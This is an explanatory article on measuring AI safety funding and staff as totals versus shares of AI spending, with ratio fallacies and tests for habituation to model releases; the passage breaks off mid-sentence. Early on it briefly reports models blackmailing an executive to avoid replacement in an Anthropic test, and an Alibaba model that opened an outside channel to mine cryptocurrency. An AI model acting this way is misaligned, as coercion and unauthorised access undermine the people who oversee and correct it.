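# Absolute and Relative Measures of AI Safety Resources During the AI Boom

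## Less safety work, or a smaller share of AI work

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Universities, charities, governments and AI companies pay for this work, which ranges from laboratory tests of whether a model deceives its users to drafting rules for the companies that build such models. People who think society neglects AI safety often say that it is shrinking. Some mean that it gets less money and fewer people than before, while others mean that it hasn't kept pace with a fast-growing industry. People easily confuse the two meanings, but safety spending can double in the same year that its share of all AI spending halves.

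### The 2,000-to-1 ratio

A single figure can leave a lot open. One example, now common in podcasts and their summaries, is the claim that $2,000 goes to making AI more powerful for every dollar that goes to making it safe. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, credits the figure to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard university textbook on AI. In March 2026 Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that Russell "did an analysis" and found "about a 2000 to one gap". Harris repeated the figure in April on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed.

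Harris gives no method for the analysis and no year for its data, though he called the gap current on *Modern Wisdom*. His description of the safety spending also varies slightly, from money for making AI "safe or understandable" to money for making it "controllable, aligned, or safe" (an aligned system pursues the goals people meant it to have). Recomputing the ratio would also require knowing what each figure covers. The larger figure might include the data centres used to answer customers' questions, or only the machines used to train new models. The smaller figure might include safety teams inside AI companies, or only independent organisations.

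Harris then cited a study from the previous year that put spending across the main AI safety organisations at about $155 million, and he guessed that the AI companies spend that much in a day. That would make the ratio about 365 to 1, not 2,000 to 1. With $155 million on the safety side, a ratio of 2,000 to 1 would require $310 billion a year on the other. Fortune (2026) reported in February that analysts expected capital expenditure on AI in the United States alone to pass $600 billion in 2026. Against the same $155 million, that is nearly 3,900 to 1, though the years do not quite match and capital expenditure pays for running AI as well as improving it. The highest of these three ratios is more than ten times the lowest, but all three could be arithmetically correct because they compare safety with different things.

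Safety work is no easier to measure. Harris often describes a test by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers gave a model the emails of an invented firm, which showed that engineers planned to replace the model and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair. According to Harris, models from other developers resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96% of trials, and Anthropic later trained a model that did so much less often. This is plainly safety work, but a count limited to independent safety organisations would miss it because an AI company did it.

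Harris reports a harder case from the Chinese company Alibaba, where a model in training opened a channel to the outside world and began to mine cryptocurrency. The company's security staff found out because a firewall had flagged the traffic. Whether a firewall engineer's salary counts as AI safety spending depends on the definition. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), a written summary of the *Modern Wisdom* episode, lists a similar counterargument, that the ratio may overlook sound engineering practice, internal audits and open research. Closing a gap of 2,000 to 1 would take an enormous amount of uncounted work. The objection is stronger for comparisons between years, because a company can move people from a safety team into ordinary engineering, which lowers the count even though the work continues.

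A ratio from a single date also doesn't show a trend. Shortform puts the figure under the heading "Ai Power Grows 2000x Faster Than Safety Measures", which presents a difference in size as a difference in speed. Harris's image of a car that accelerates "by 2,000x" while nobody steers invites the same mistake. If both kinds of spending doubled every year, they would grow equally fast and the ratio would stay at 2,000 to 1. To tell whether safety's share is rising or falling, one needs the ratio for at least two dates, with the same things counted each time.

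### What counts as a safety resource

Safety resources are the money, staff, computing power and attention that people give to preventing harm from AI systems. These may not rise and fall together. A foundation may raise its grants in a year when newspapers lose interest, and a company may hire safety researchers without giving them more computing power.

The size of these totals depends on what counts as safety. Narrow safety covers severe risks from advanced AI, including misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon. Broad safety adds fairness, robustness (whether a system still works under unusual or hostile conditions), explainability and similar work. A bank that checks whether its lending model treats applicants fairly is doing safety work only in the broad sense, while Anthropic's blackmail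 test counts under both definitions. The choice of definition can also change the trend, since a surge of papers on fairness would raise only the broad count.

The measured total of AI safety work could fall even as safety practice improves. A 2017 forum discussion, *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on ...*, includes the argument that civil engineers speak of building bridges, not "bridges that don't fall down", and take it for granted that bridges should stand. If AI developers came to think the same way, safety would stop being a separate activity with a separate budget. Nothing suggests that this has happened on a large scale, but the possibility is a reason to look for the cause of any reported fall.

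An absolute measure gives a safety total in its own units, such as dollars a year, full-time staff or number of papers. A relative measure, or share, divides that total by a larger one. The safety quantity on top is the numerator, and the quantity it is divided by is the denominator. Russell's ratio is a relative measure turned upside down. With safety on top it becomes one part in 2,000, or 0.05%. (Strictly, a ratio of 2,000 to 1 makes safety one part in 2,001 of the two sides together. The difference is trivial at this scale, but it would not be at a ratio of 2 to 1, where safety has a third of the whole and not a half.)

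### Two claims and four combinations

With these terms the two claims can take an exact form:

- **Safety resources fell.** The total of a stated kind of safety resource was smaller in a later period than in an earlier one.
- **Safety resources fell as a share of X.** That total, divided by X, was smaller in the later period than in the earlier one.

Saying that "safety's share fell" is incomplete without specifying what safety is being compared with, because safety can shrink relative to one measure of AI activity while growing relative to another. For example, safety papers might make up a growing share of all AI papers in the same years that safety grants shrink relative to AI investment.

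Total safety work and its share of AI work can each rise or fall, which gives four combinations. In an invented example, a country spends $10 million a year on AI safety out of $1 billion on AI as a whole, a share of 1%. The table shows four ways the next year might go.

| Safety total | Safety share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Safety rises to $30 million and all AI spending to $2 billion, for a share of 1.5% |
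| Up | Down | Safety rises to $15 million and all AI spending to $3 billion, for a share of 0.5% |
| Down | Up | Safety falls to $8 million and all AI spending to $400 million, for a share of 2% |
| Down | Down | Safety falls to $8 million while all AI spending rises to $2 billion, for a share of 0.4% |

When total safety spending and its share of AI spending move in the same direction, it hardly matters which one a speaker means. Disputes arise when they move in opposite directions. If safety spending rises from $10 million to $15 million while AI spending triples, a government can advertise a 50% increase and its critics can protest that safety's share has halved, and both will be right. The total might fall while the share rises in a slump, if investors cut AI spending faster than funders cut safety spending. In the example, safety's share doubles even though safety spending falls by a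 fifth.

The AI boom is the rapid growth in AI investment, use and capability that followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. When a field grows this quickly, safety work can grow substantially while its share of the field falls. If the field doubles in a year, for example, safety work can grow by 90% and still lose share. In a field that grows by only 2% a year, a falling share means that safety work shrank or grew by less than 2%, so a smaller share is nearly equivalent to less safety work.

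Some rough historical figures fit this pattern. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, that total AI safety spending was about $9 million in 2017. In February of that year, a comment in the forum discussion with the bridge argument put funding for AI research at "something like 100 times" the funding for AI safety research. Compared with the figures that Harris cites, total safety spending has grown about seventeenfold, while the ratio has risen from 100 to 1 to 2,000 to 1, which would make safety's share a twentieth of what it was.

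That comparison is not very reliable. The comment was about research funding and came with no method, whereas Russell's ratio includes whatever makes AI more powerful, so the twentyfold drop may reflect the different denominators as much as any real change. The rise in total safety spending seems more reliable, because the later estimate of $155 million is far larger than the earlier $9 million, even though it covers only the main organisations and the earlier one was meant to cover all safety spending. The two estimates may still define safety differently.

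Neither claim settles whether safety gets enough money. The economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate how much would be enough, based on the size of the danger. His modelling, which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described in January, puts the best level of spending on AI risk at 1% of US gross domestic product or more, which is over $310 billion a year, and in some scenarios at more than 20%. The $310 billion happens to be 2,000 times Harris's $155 million, but Jones was not comparing safety spending with the spending of AI companies. If he is right, safety spending could rise tenfold and gain share, yet still be far too small. Someone who thought the danger was slight could be unconcerned even if total safety spending fell.

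### The question of habituation

Many complaints about shrinking safety work reflect a suspicion that people have got used to AI. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, as when someone who moves in beside a railway stops waking for the trains. For AI, the stimulus is a capability release, the public launch of a model clearly more able than earlier ones, and the response is the money, staff, computing power or attention that then goes to safety. Society would be habituating if each later jump in capability drew a smaller safety response. Tristan Harris expressed a similar fear in an April 2026 episode of Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). He worried about a state of "derealization or desensitization" towards AI's dangers, though he blamed science-fiction films and not a long run of releases. He had himself responded strongly to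 an earlier capability jump. In January 2023 people inside AI companies called to warn him about the model that became GPT-4, and his organisation, until then known for its work on social media, turned to AI. A strong reaction early in the boom is compatible with both habituation and lasting concern, and only the reactions to later releases could distinguish them. A falling share is weak evidence of habituation, because the industry's growth can push the share down even when every release brings the same number of extra dollars for safety. A rising total does not rule out habituation either. If three successive releases brought increases of $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, the total would reach a new high each time while the response weakened.

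## How a total can rise while its share falls

How far an industry's growth pushes down safety's share depends on how fast each of the two grew. Write N for the safety total, D for the larger total and s for the share, so that s = N/D. A growth factor is the later amount divided by the earlier one. Something that rises by 40% has a growth factor of 1.4, and something that doubles has a growth factor of 2. Dividing the later share by the earlier one gives a simple rule:

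new share / old share = growth factor of N / growth factor of D

The country in the earlier example spends $1 billion on AI, including $10 million, or 1%, on safety. (All figures in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.) The next year, safety spending rises 40% to $14 million, and AI spending rises 100% to $2 billion. Safety's share falls to 0.7%, which is 70% of the old share because 1.4/2 = 0.7.

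If safety spending rises by 40% while AI spending rises by 100%, safety's share falls by 30%, not by the 60% that subtracting the percentages would give. Subtraction is a good approximation when growth is slow. If safety spending grows by 3% and AI spending by 5%, subtraction gives a fall of 2%, and the true figure is 1.9%. In a boom, it can give impossible results. If AI spending tripled while safety spending rose by 40%, subtraction would give a fall of 160%, but a share can't fall by more than 100%.

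Growth compounds, so the effect of a difference in growth rates builds up from year to year. If safety spending grows 40% a year and AI spending grows 100% a year, then after three years safety spending has nearly tripled, to $27 million, but AI spending has grown eightfold, and safety's share has dropped to about a third of what it was.

The same rule can be used to estimate how much AI spending grew. If safety spending grew seventeenfold after 2017 while its share fell to a twentieth of its earlier level, as the rough historical figures suggest, the AI spending it is measured against must have grown about 340-fold. Anyone with records of AI spending can check this estimate.

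A share alone doesn't show whether its numerator or its denominator changed. *Ratios in regression analyses with causal questions* (Mooldijk, Labrecque and colleagues, 2024) describes how medical researchers overlooked this when studying blood vessels in the eye. They divided the width of the retina's small arteries by the width of its small veins, and took a low ratio as a sign of narrowed arteries. Some of the links they found between this ratio and heart disease later turned out to come partly from wider veins.

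### The share of new money

The same result looks different from the side of the new money. AI spending in the example grew by $1 billion, of which safety received $4 million. Safety's marginal share, its part of the newly added resources, was therefore 0.4%. Half of the $2 billion is old money with a safety share of 1%, and the other half is new money with a safety share of 0.4%, which averages to 0.7%. When the old and new amounts differ in size, the average has to be weighted:

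new share = (old D / new D) × old share + (added D / new D) × marginal share

When AI spending grows, safety's new share is a weighted average of its existing share and its marginal share, which is its share of the added spending. Safety's share therefore rises only if its marginal share is higher than its existing share. This is the same condition as safety spending growing at a faster rate than AI spending, but it is often easier to apply to a news story about a new fund or hiring round.

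The marginal share can also rise while the overall share keeps falling. Suppose AI spending doubles again, to $4 billion, and safety gets $12 million of the additional $2 billion. The marginal share rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, but this is still below the previous overall share of 0.7%, so the overall share falls to 0.65%. Someone who tracked only the overall share would see a second year of decline and miss that safety received a larger share of new spending than the year before.

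In a slump the rule reverses, and safety's share rises if safety spending makes up a smaller proportion of the money withdrawn than of the original total. In the earlier example of a slump, safety's share doubled because only $2 million of the $600 million withdrawn, a third of 1%, came from safety.

Marginal shares can mislead because they are calculated from net changes. A $4 million increase might be $10 million of new grants less $6 million of expired ones. Marginal shares also become erratic when the larger total barely changes. If AI spending rose by $5 million in a year and safety spending by $4 million, the marginal share would be 80%, but that would not show that anyone had a policy of spending 80% of new money on safety.

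### Small bases

Safety spending can grow faster than AI spending for years and still be a small share of it. Suppose safety spending starts at $10 million in a $10 billion industry, a share of 0.1%, and doubles every year while AI spending grows by 50% a year. After five years, safety spending has grown by 3,100% to $320 million, but AI spending has reached $76 billion, so safety's share is 0.42%. Safety spending has risen by $310 million, while AI spending has risen by about $66 billion.

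To find how long safety would take to reach a target share, divide the logarithm of the increase needed by the logarithm of the yearly increase:

years = log(target share / present share) / log(growth factor of N / growth factor of D)

The table applies this to a field that starts at 0.1% and aims for 1%, in an industry that grows by 50% a year.

| Safety's growth per year | Share after five years | Years to reach 1% |
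|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.07% | Never |
| 60% | 0.14% | 36 |
| 100% | 0.42% | 8 |
| 200% | 3.2% | 3.3 |

If safety spending grows only slightly faster than the industry, its share rises slowly. Even at 60% growth a year, safety spending would need more than three decades to raise its share tenfold. If it doubled every year, the same rise would take about eight years and require spending to grow 256-fold.

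The formula assumes that both growth rates hold throughout, which they can't over long periods. An industry that began by spending $10 billion a year and grew by 50% a year for 36 years would be spending about $20 quadrillion a year, many times what the whole world produces. The 36-year figure is better read as a description of how slowly the share is moving now than as a forecast.

Growth rates are also volatile when the base is small. In a field that receives $10 million a year, one additional $5 million grant raises funding by 50%, and funding falls by a third when the grant ends. A single funder can cause both changes by paying out three years of support at once.

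### Organisations that grow at different speeds

When an industry consists of several companies, its combined share can fall even if every company raises its own. The sizes in this example could be staff or any other resource.

| | Size before | Safety before | Size after | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| Lab B | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 27 (3%) |
| Both labs | 200 | 12 (6%) | 1,000 | 39 (3.9%) |

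Both labs have a larger share of their staff working on safety than before, and the total number of people working on safety has more than tripled. But the combined share has fallen from 6% to 3.9%, because Lab B, where only a small share of staff work on safety, has grown from half of the two labs' combined staff to nine tenths.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In 1973, for example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programs and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination against women. But women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected most applicants, and an analysis that accounted for this found a small bias in their favour.

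The fall in the labs' combined share can be split into two parts. If both labs had stayed at their original size, their new safety percentages would have given 15 people out of 200, or 7.5%. The labs' own decisions about safety therefore added 1.5 percentage points, and Lab B's growth took away 3.6. (With the later sizes as the starting point, the split is 1.1 points added and 3.2 taken away.)

Both figures are correct. The 3.9% measures how much of the industry's workforce does safety work. Figures for each company are better for checking whether AI companies have lost interest in safety, which in this example they have not. A start-up with no safety staff has the same effect as Lab B, lowering the industry's share when it opens even though no company has cut its safety work.

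Averaging the labs' percentages gives a different result. The average rises from 6% (the mean of 10% and 2%) to 7.5% (the mean of 12% and 3%), so a survey that reported the average lab's share would show a rise. Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) point out to fellow obesity researchers in *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data* that the mean of several ratios generally differs from the ratio of the means. Their example is a gallstone study that used the ratio of two skinfold measurements. Confusing the two calculations would have shifted a result by 0.1, which was the whole difference between the men who developed gallstones and the men who didn't.

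### Several years in one figure

Adding years together can hide a trend in much the same way. In the next table, two countries each publish 7,000 AI papers over three years, and 180 of these papers are about safety.

| | All AI papers | Safety papers, country X | Safety papers, country Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 10 (1%) |
| Year 2 | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 40 (2%) |
| Year 3 | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 130 (3.25%) |
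| All three years | 7,000 | 180 (2.6%) | 180 (2.6%) |

Safety's share halved in country X and more than tripled in country Y. A report that gave only the pooled share of 2.6% would make the countries look identical.

In a growing field, the pooled share also gives more weight to the most recent years, since they contain most of the papers. Country X's three yearly shares average 3%, but more than half of its papers are from the last year, when the share was 2%. A pooled share can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling, but it can be useful for comparing fields or countries over the same period, particularly if yearly counts are so small that they fluctuate.

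### Two shares with the same denominator

Researchers sometimes ask whether two shares move together. They might compare safety grants and AI scholarships, each as a share of AI investment. Because both shares have the same denominator, they can rise and fall together even when the grants and scholarships are unrelated.

The statistician Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897 and named it spurious correlation. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no such pattern) to 1 (they rise together). Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* illustrates the problem with bones. If you group measurements of three different bones in threes at random, then divide two of the measurements in each group by the third, the two ratios will have a correlation of about 0.5 even though the measurements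 are unrelated. This happens because the ratios share a denominator, and a larger denominator makes both ratios smaller.

The effect can be much stronger than that, as four years of invented spending figures show.

| Year | Safety grants | AI scholarships | AI investment | Grants' share | Scholarships' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $20 million | $1 billion | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | $12 million | $20 million | $2 billion | 0.6% | 1.0% |
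| 3 | $12 million | $24 million | $1 billion | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 4 | $10 million | $24 million | $2 billion | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Between any two of the three dollar amounts, the correlation is exactly zero. Between the two shares it is 0.97. Pearson's approximate formula for unrelated quantities X and Y, both divided by D, explains why:

correlation = V_D² / √((V_X² + V_D²)(V_Y² + V_D²))

Here V is the coefficient of variation, a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean, which measures how much it varies relative to its size. If X, Y and D all vary equally by this measure, the formula gives 0.5, as with the bones. If D varies much more than X and Y, the result approaches 1. If D never changes, the result is zero. *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data*, a simulation study of diets and daily activities, stresses that dividing by a constant total creates no false association.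 For example, hours of exercise can be expressed as a share of the day without creating one, since every day has 24 hours. AI investment changes greatly during a boom, so dividing by it can create a false association.

A share is also likely to correlate with its own denominator. In the table, safety's share and AI investment have a correlation of −0.96, although investment has no effect on the grants. A chart of the two would seem to show investment crowding out safety.

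Comparing such a correlation with zero can reverse a conclusion. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, re-examined data on 47 gum-disease lesions before and after surgery. Lesions that were deeper at the start seemed to shrink by a larger percentage, with a correlation of 0.354. But the percentage is itself calculated from the starting depth, and Tu found that the correlation would have been about 0.63 if depth had made no difference to the percentage. The observed correlation was well below that, so the deeper lesions had actually shrunk by a smaller percentage.

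The usual remedy is to stop dividing. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, showed that ratios can also produce misleading results in regression, a method that estimates how one quantity depends on several others, and recommended avoiding them there. If a ratio does go into a regression, Kronmal would have its numerator and denominator go in separately as well. For the grants and scholarships, this means giving the denominator its own place in the equation:

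safety grants = a + b × scholarships + c × AI investment

Fitted to the four years in the table, b and c both come out at zero, which is correct.

Treating the denominator separately also avoids an assumption built into division. Allison and colleagues explain that dividing N by D fully adjusts for D only if N is proportional to D, so that N would be zero if D were. Safety funding may not be proportional to AI spending. Suppose foundations give $10 million a year regardless of AI spending, and companies add 0.2% of all AI spending. When AI spending is $1 billion, safety gets $12 million, or 1.2%. When AI spending reaches $10 billion, safety gets $30 million, or 0.3%. The share has fallen by three quarters, although neither group has changed how it funds safety and safety's marginal share was 0.2% throughout.

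Kronmal's remedy has a weakness that matters in studies of capability releases. McCaw (2026), in *Ratio Variables in Regression*, a commentary on heart research, warns that including the denominator in the regression can create a false effect when the cause under study also changes the denominator. Suppose a major release raises AI investment but has no effect on safety grants, while general enthusiasm about technology raises both. The regression compares months with equal investment. In the months with a release, part of that investment came from the release, so enthusiasm must have been lower, and safety grants were lower too. The release would therefore appear to have reduced safety grants, which could easily be mistaken for habituation. McCaw recommends first examining the numerator and the denominator separately, which here means checking how safety grants and AI investment each changed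 after a release.

According to *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, whether ratios or the original amounts mislead depends on which of them the causes act on directly. If a company reserves a fixed percentage of its computers for safety research, its decision acts directly on the percentage, and the amount follows from it. A foundation that sets its grants in dollars, without regard to what the industry spends, is instead choosing the amount, and the share is a result of that choice.

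### A checklist for ratio claims

- **Get both parts of the ratio, at both dates.** Safety's share can fall because safety shrank, because AI grew, because both grew but AI grew faster, or because both shrank but safety shrank faster.
- **Divide the growth factors.** Subtracting percentages exaggerates the change when growth is fast.
- **Work out the marginal share.** It may be rising while the overall share falls.
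- **Ask for the starting amount** behind any impressive growth rate.
- **Check who is included.** A few fast-growing companies, or some new ones, can move the combined share on their own.
- **Ask for yearly figures** if the share covers several years.
- **Repeat any comparison between two shares with the undivided amounts.** If the pattern disappears, the common denominator probably produced it.

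## What habituation means and what data could show it

In the psychology of learning, a weakened response counts as habituation only if the animal can still sense the stimulus and make the response. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a cat that turns its head towards a ringing bell, but less often and less far as the ringing continues. A tired neck or ears that had stopped picking up the sound would have the same effect, but neither counts as habituation.

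Researchers can rule out deafness by recording electrical activity where the ear's signals first reach the brain, because the bell still produces as much activity there as before. To rule out fatigue, they can let a mouse run past and then ring the bell again. The cat may turn towards the bell again, which psychologists call dishabituation. Seeing a mouse wouldn't restore tired neck muscles. Researchers can also switch to a different sound. Habituation is specific to its stimulus, so a habituated cat should respond more to the new sound than to the old one, whereas a tired cat would respond weakly to both. Giving the cat a rest is less informative, because habituated responses and tired muscles both recover with rest.

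The standard list of nine features of habituation comes from a 1966 paper by Thompson and Spencer, and a Florida State University course handout, *Characteristics of Habituation*, sets them out. Researchers who study habituation in many species met in 2007 to revise the list. The resulting review, *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009), made substantial changes to only a few features and added a tenth, on long-term habituation. Two of the original nine are important for AI: a response fades faster when the stimulus comes more often, and more slowly when the stimulus is strong.

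Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, explains these patterns as a sensible way of learning about danger. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature, contracts when something disturbs it, and contracting interferes with feeding, so it does better if it learns to ignore harmless ripples. In Gershman's model, the strength of a response equals the probability, as the organism estimates it, that the stimulus exceeds a danger threshold:

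response = Φ((estimated intensity − danger threshold) / uncertainty)

Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability, using the normal bell curve. If the threshold is 1, the estimate is 0 and the uncertainty is 1, the response is 16%. Repetition makes the organism surer of its estimate, and when the uncertainty has halved, the response falls to 2%. If the estimate is 2, which is above the threshold, the same halving raises the response from 84% to 98%. Psychologists call such an increase sensitization.

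On this account, a weakening response is not necessarily a sign of complacency. A well-informed society would respond less to each AI release if one after another proved harmless, and its response should grow if the releases looked more dangerous as people learned more about them.

### From an animal to a society

Something very like habituation can happen to a whole population. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion tweets from the United States to count weather-related tweets by county and week. In cold places and seasons, unusual cold made people tweet about the weather more. Where the same unusual cold had recurred for more than five years, the extra tweets had disappeared. Because Twitter use varied between counties and over time, the researchers included the number of users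 as a separate variable in their regression instead of dividing by it, much as Kronmal recommends.

People's moods didn't adapt in the same way. In tweets that had nothing to do with the weather, extreme temperatures still went with more negative language after five to ten years of exposure. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* adds that suicide rates and emergency department visits also show no adaptation. The same people had stopped remarking on the weather but still suffered from it. This is a reason to test safety money, staff, computing power and attention separately, since newspapers could lose interest in AI releases even if funders didn't.

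One feature of habituation in animals, recovery of the response after a rest from the stimulus, cannot be tested in a society while AI companies keep releasing models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a study of how bond markets react to new AI models, counts the major release dates of four leading companies: one in 2022 (ChatGPT's), six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. More frequent releases are a reason to expect habituation, although more capable models may also be a stronger stimulus, which would slow it down.

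Stimulus specificity and dishabituation are more promising. To test the first, researchers could compare responses to product launches with responses to a different kind of event, such as a cyberattack by an AI system. If funders and journalists respond less and less to launches but as strongly as ever to attacks, habituation is a good explanation. If they respond weakly to both, they may be overworked. Dishabituation would mean that an ordinary launch drew a stronger response after an attack than a similar launch had drawn before it. Researchers could use the surge of concern about AI in September 2026 to look for this.

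A weak reaction to a release is evidence of habituation only if people noticed the release. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, with record scores on several difficult tests. Many mainstream news sites did not mention it in the following weeks, according to an essay in TIME, and some headlines from around that time suggested that AI progress was slowing. The essay attributes this to a growing gap between what insiders and the public see. People who never heard of o3 cannot have become habituated to it, although editors who heard of it and chose not to cover it might have.

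### The share argument

People who infer habituation from safety's falling share rely on an argument like this:

1. Safety's share of AI investment fell after each of several releases.
2. The share measures society's response to a release.
3. Nothing else moved the share.
4. Therefore society's response is weakening, and it is habituating.

Premise 1 can be settled from records once someone has chosen the denominator and the dates. Premise 2 is more doubtful. Habituation begins with a strong response that later fades, as when the cat turns sharply at the first ring and barely at the tenth. If safety's share falls after the first release, then by this measure the first response was already negative. Habituation would appear as a share that rose a lot after the first release, a little after the second and hardly at all after the third.

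Premise 3 is false if the boom raised AI investment for separate reasons, such as growing sales or rivalry between companies. A release can also change the denominator directly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 releases by leading developers. Over three days, the companies most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by about 1.1%, compared with 0.3% around 36 releases by other developers. Rising share prices make it easier for companies to raise money, though they are not themselves investment. Safety's share could therefore fall because investors responded strongly, even if safety funders responded as strongly as ever.

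Safety's share of spending can also rise without anyone doing more for safety. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes part of the reaction to claims that R1 had been unusually cheap to train, which implied that AI companies might need fewer chips. If they had cut their spending on chips as a result, safety's share would have risen even if safety spending had stayed the same.

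The premises do support the more modest conclusion that safety funding grew less than investment did. That would be true whether society was losing interest in safety or had never cared much about it.

### The totals argument

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Safety totals rose after each release.
2. The rise measures society's response.
3. Therefore the response has not weakened, and there is no habituation.

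Premise 2 is the weak point, because the totals may have been rising anyway. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* compiled grants from the main AI safety funds over several years and found an average increase of about $13 million a year. If funding rose by $13 million in the year after a release, the release may have had no effect. Even if every rise were a response to a release, the rises might be getting smaller.

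Unrelated events can also push a total down. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given AI safety projects an estimated $32 million between February and August of that year, while Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave about $73 million in all of 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss of expected funding across all causes at several hundred million dollars a year. A comparison of safety funding before and after ChatGPT would therefore understate the response to its release. Later responses would look stronger by comparison, which would make any habituation harder to detect.

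Totals of public attention are also flawed because attention to AI is not always concern about safety. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after several releases. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the share of posts about a gap between users' expectations and the product rose by 19 percentage points. A simple count of posts about AI would combine those complaints with fears of catastrophe.

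### Three releases, measured six ways

In an invented example, safety funding and AI investment both grow after each of three releases. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column gives the conclusion someone might draw from each row alone.

| | Start | After release 1 | After release 2 | After release 3 | Habituation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 | – |
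| Safety funding | 100 | 150 | 210 | 280 | No |
| Increase in safety funding | – | 50 | 60 | 70 | No |
| Growth rate of safety funding | – | 50% | 40% | 33% | Yes |
| Safety's share of AI investment | 1% | 0.75% | 0.47% | 0.28% | Yes |
| Safety's share of added investment | – | 0.5% | 0.24% | 0.13% | Yes |
| Safety funding as a share of the original 10,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.8% | No |

Three measures suggest habituation and three suggest none, although all six describe the same funding. The last row is the safety total divided by a constant, so it shows the same total in different units. Comparing it with the actual share shows that the whole fall from 1% to 0.28% came from growth in AI investment.

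The increases and the growth rates give different results, even though neither involves AI investment. Growth rates tend to fall as a total gets larger. If funders had added 50 after every release, the growth rate would have fallen from 50% to 33% to 25%. To keep the rate at 50%, they would have had to add 50, then 75, then about 113.

We still need to estimate what would have happened without the releases. Suppose funding had been growing by either 40 or 40% a period before the first release. The table shows the actual increases minus each trend, with the 40% applied to the previous period's total.

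| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual increase | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Increase beyond a trend of 40 a period | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Increase beyond a trend of 40% a period | 10 | 0 | −14 |

The response triples under the steady trend, but under the compound trend it falls to zero and then turns negative. Someone who chose the trend after seeing the results could reach either conclusion, so a fair test requires choosing it beforehand. Earlier data would help with that choice, because funding in the two periods before the start would have been 20 and 60 on the steady trend and 51 and 71 on the compound trend.

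### A better test

Moore and colleagues could compare counties with different histories of heat and cold. An AI release reaches nearly everyone at once, and no similar country has missed the earlier ones, so a forecast has to serve as the comparison. The response to a release can then be defined as:

response = (actual increase − increase expected from the trend) / size of the capability jump

The division is necessary because AI companies don't repeat the same stimulus. Nobody can launch GPT-4 a second time to see whether funders respond less. In the example with the steady trend, the extra funding was 10, 20 and 30. If the capability jumps were 1, 2 and 3, the response per unit would be 10 every time, and there would be no habituation. If they were 1, 4 and 10, the response per unit would fall from 10 to 5 to 3. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which asks whether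 people are becoming harsher judges of AI, avoids the problem of a changing stimulus. It uses blind public votes on models that stayed the same for the whole period, so any change in the votes can't come from a change in the models.

Andrews and Farboodi measured the news in each release using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. They checked whether the forecast arrival date of general AI moved nearer or further away in the weeks around the release. It moved nearer for 17 of their 30 release dates, and US government bond yields fell significantly only around those 17. But a shift in a forecast measures surprise, and a large jump in capability that everybody expected might not move the forecast at all. Benchmark scores are closer to capability itself, though they stop being useful when models approach 100%. Running the test with both measures would be sensible.

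Timing is another difficulty, because responses can come days after a release or even before it. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to 27 January, so a count that stopped after five days would have missed it. Financial markets also took several days to react to R1, but they reacted almost immediately to a later Chinese model, Kimi K3. Bond yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a typical release, perhaps because outside experts often get access to a model before the public does.

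Grants take longer, and their timing is changing. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) published *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which describes a campaign to speed up its grant decisions. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. If decisions get faster, a fixed six-month window will capture more of the response to recent releases than to early ones, which could hide habituation. The test should therefore use several windows, all chosen in advance.

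The windows will also overlap. Andrews and Farboodi had 30 release dates in 38 months and looked at 30 trading days on either side of each. They used a regression that adds up the effects of all the releases whose windows include a given day. As they acknowledge, this fully separates the releases only if each has the same effect, and habituation means that later ones have less. A test for habituation has to let the effect change with the order of the releases:

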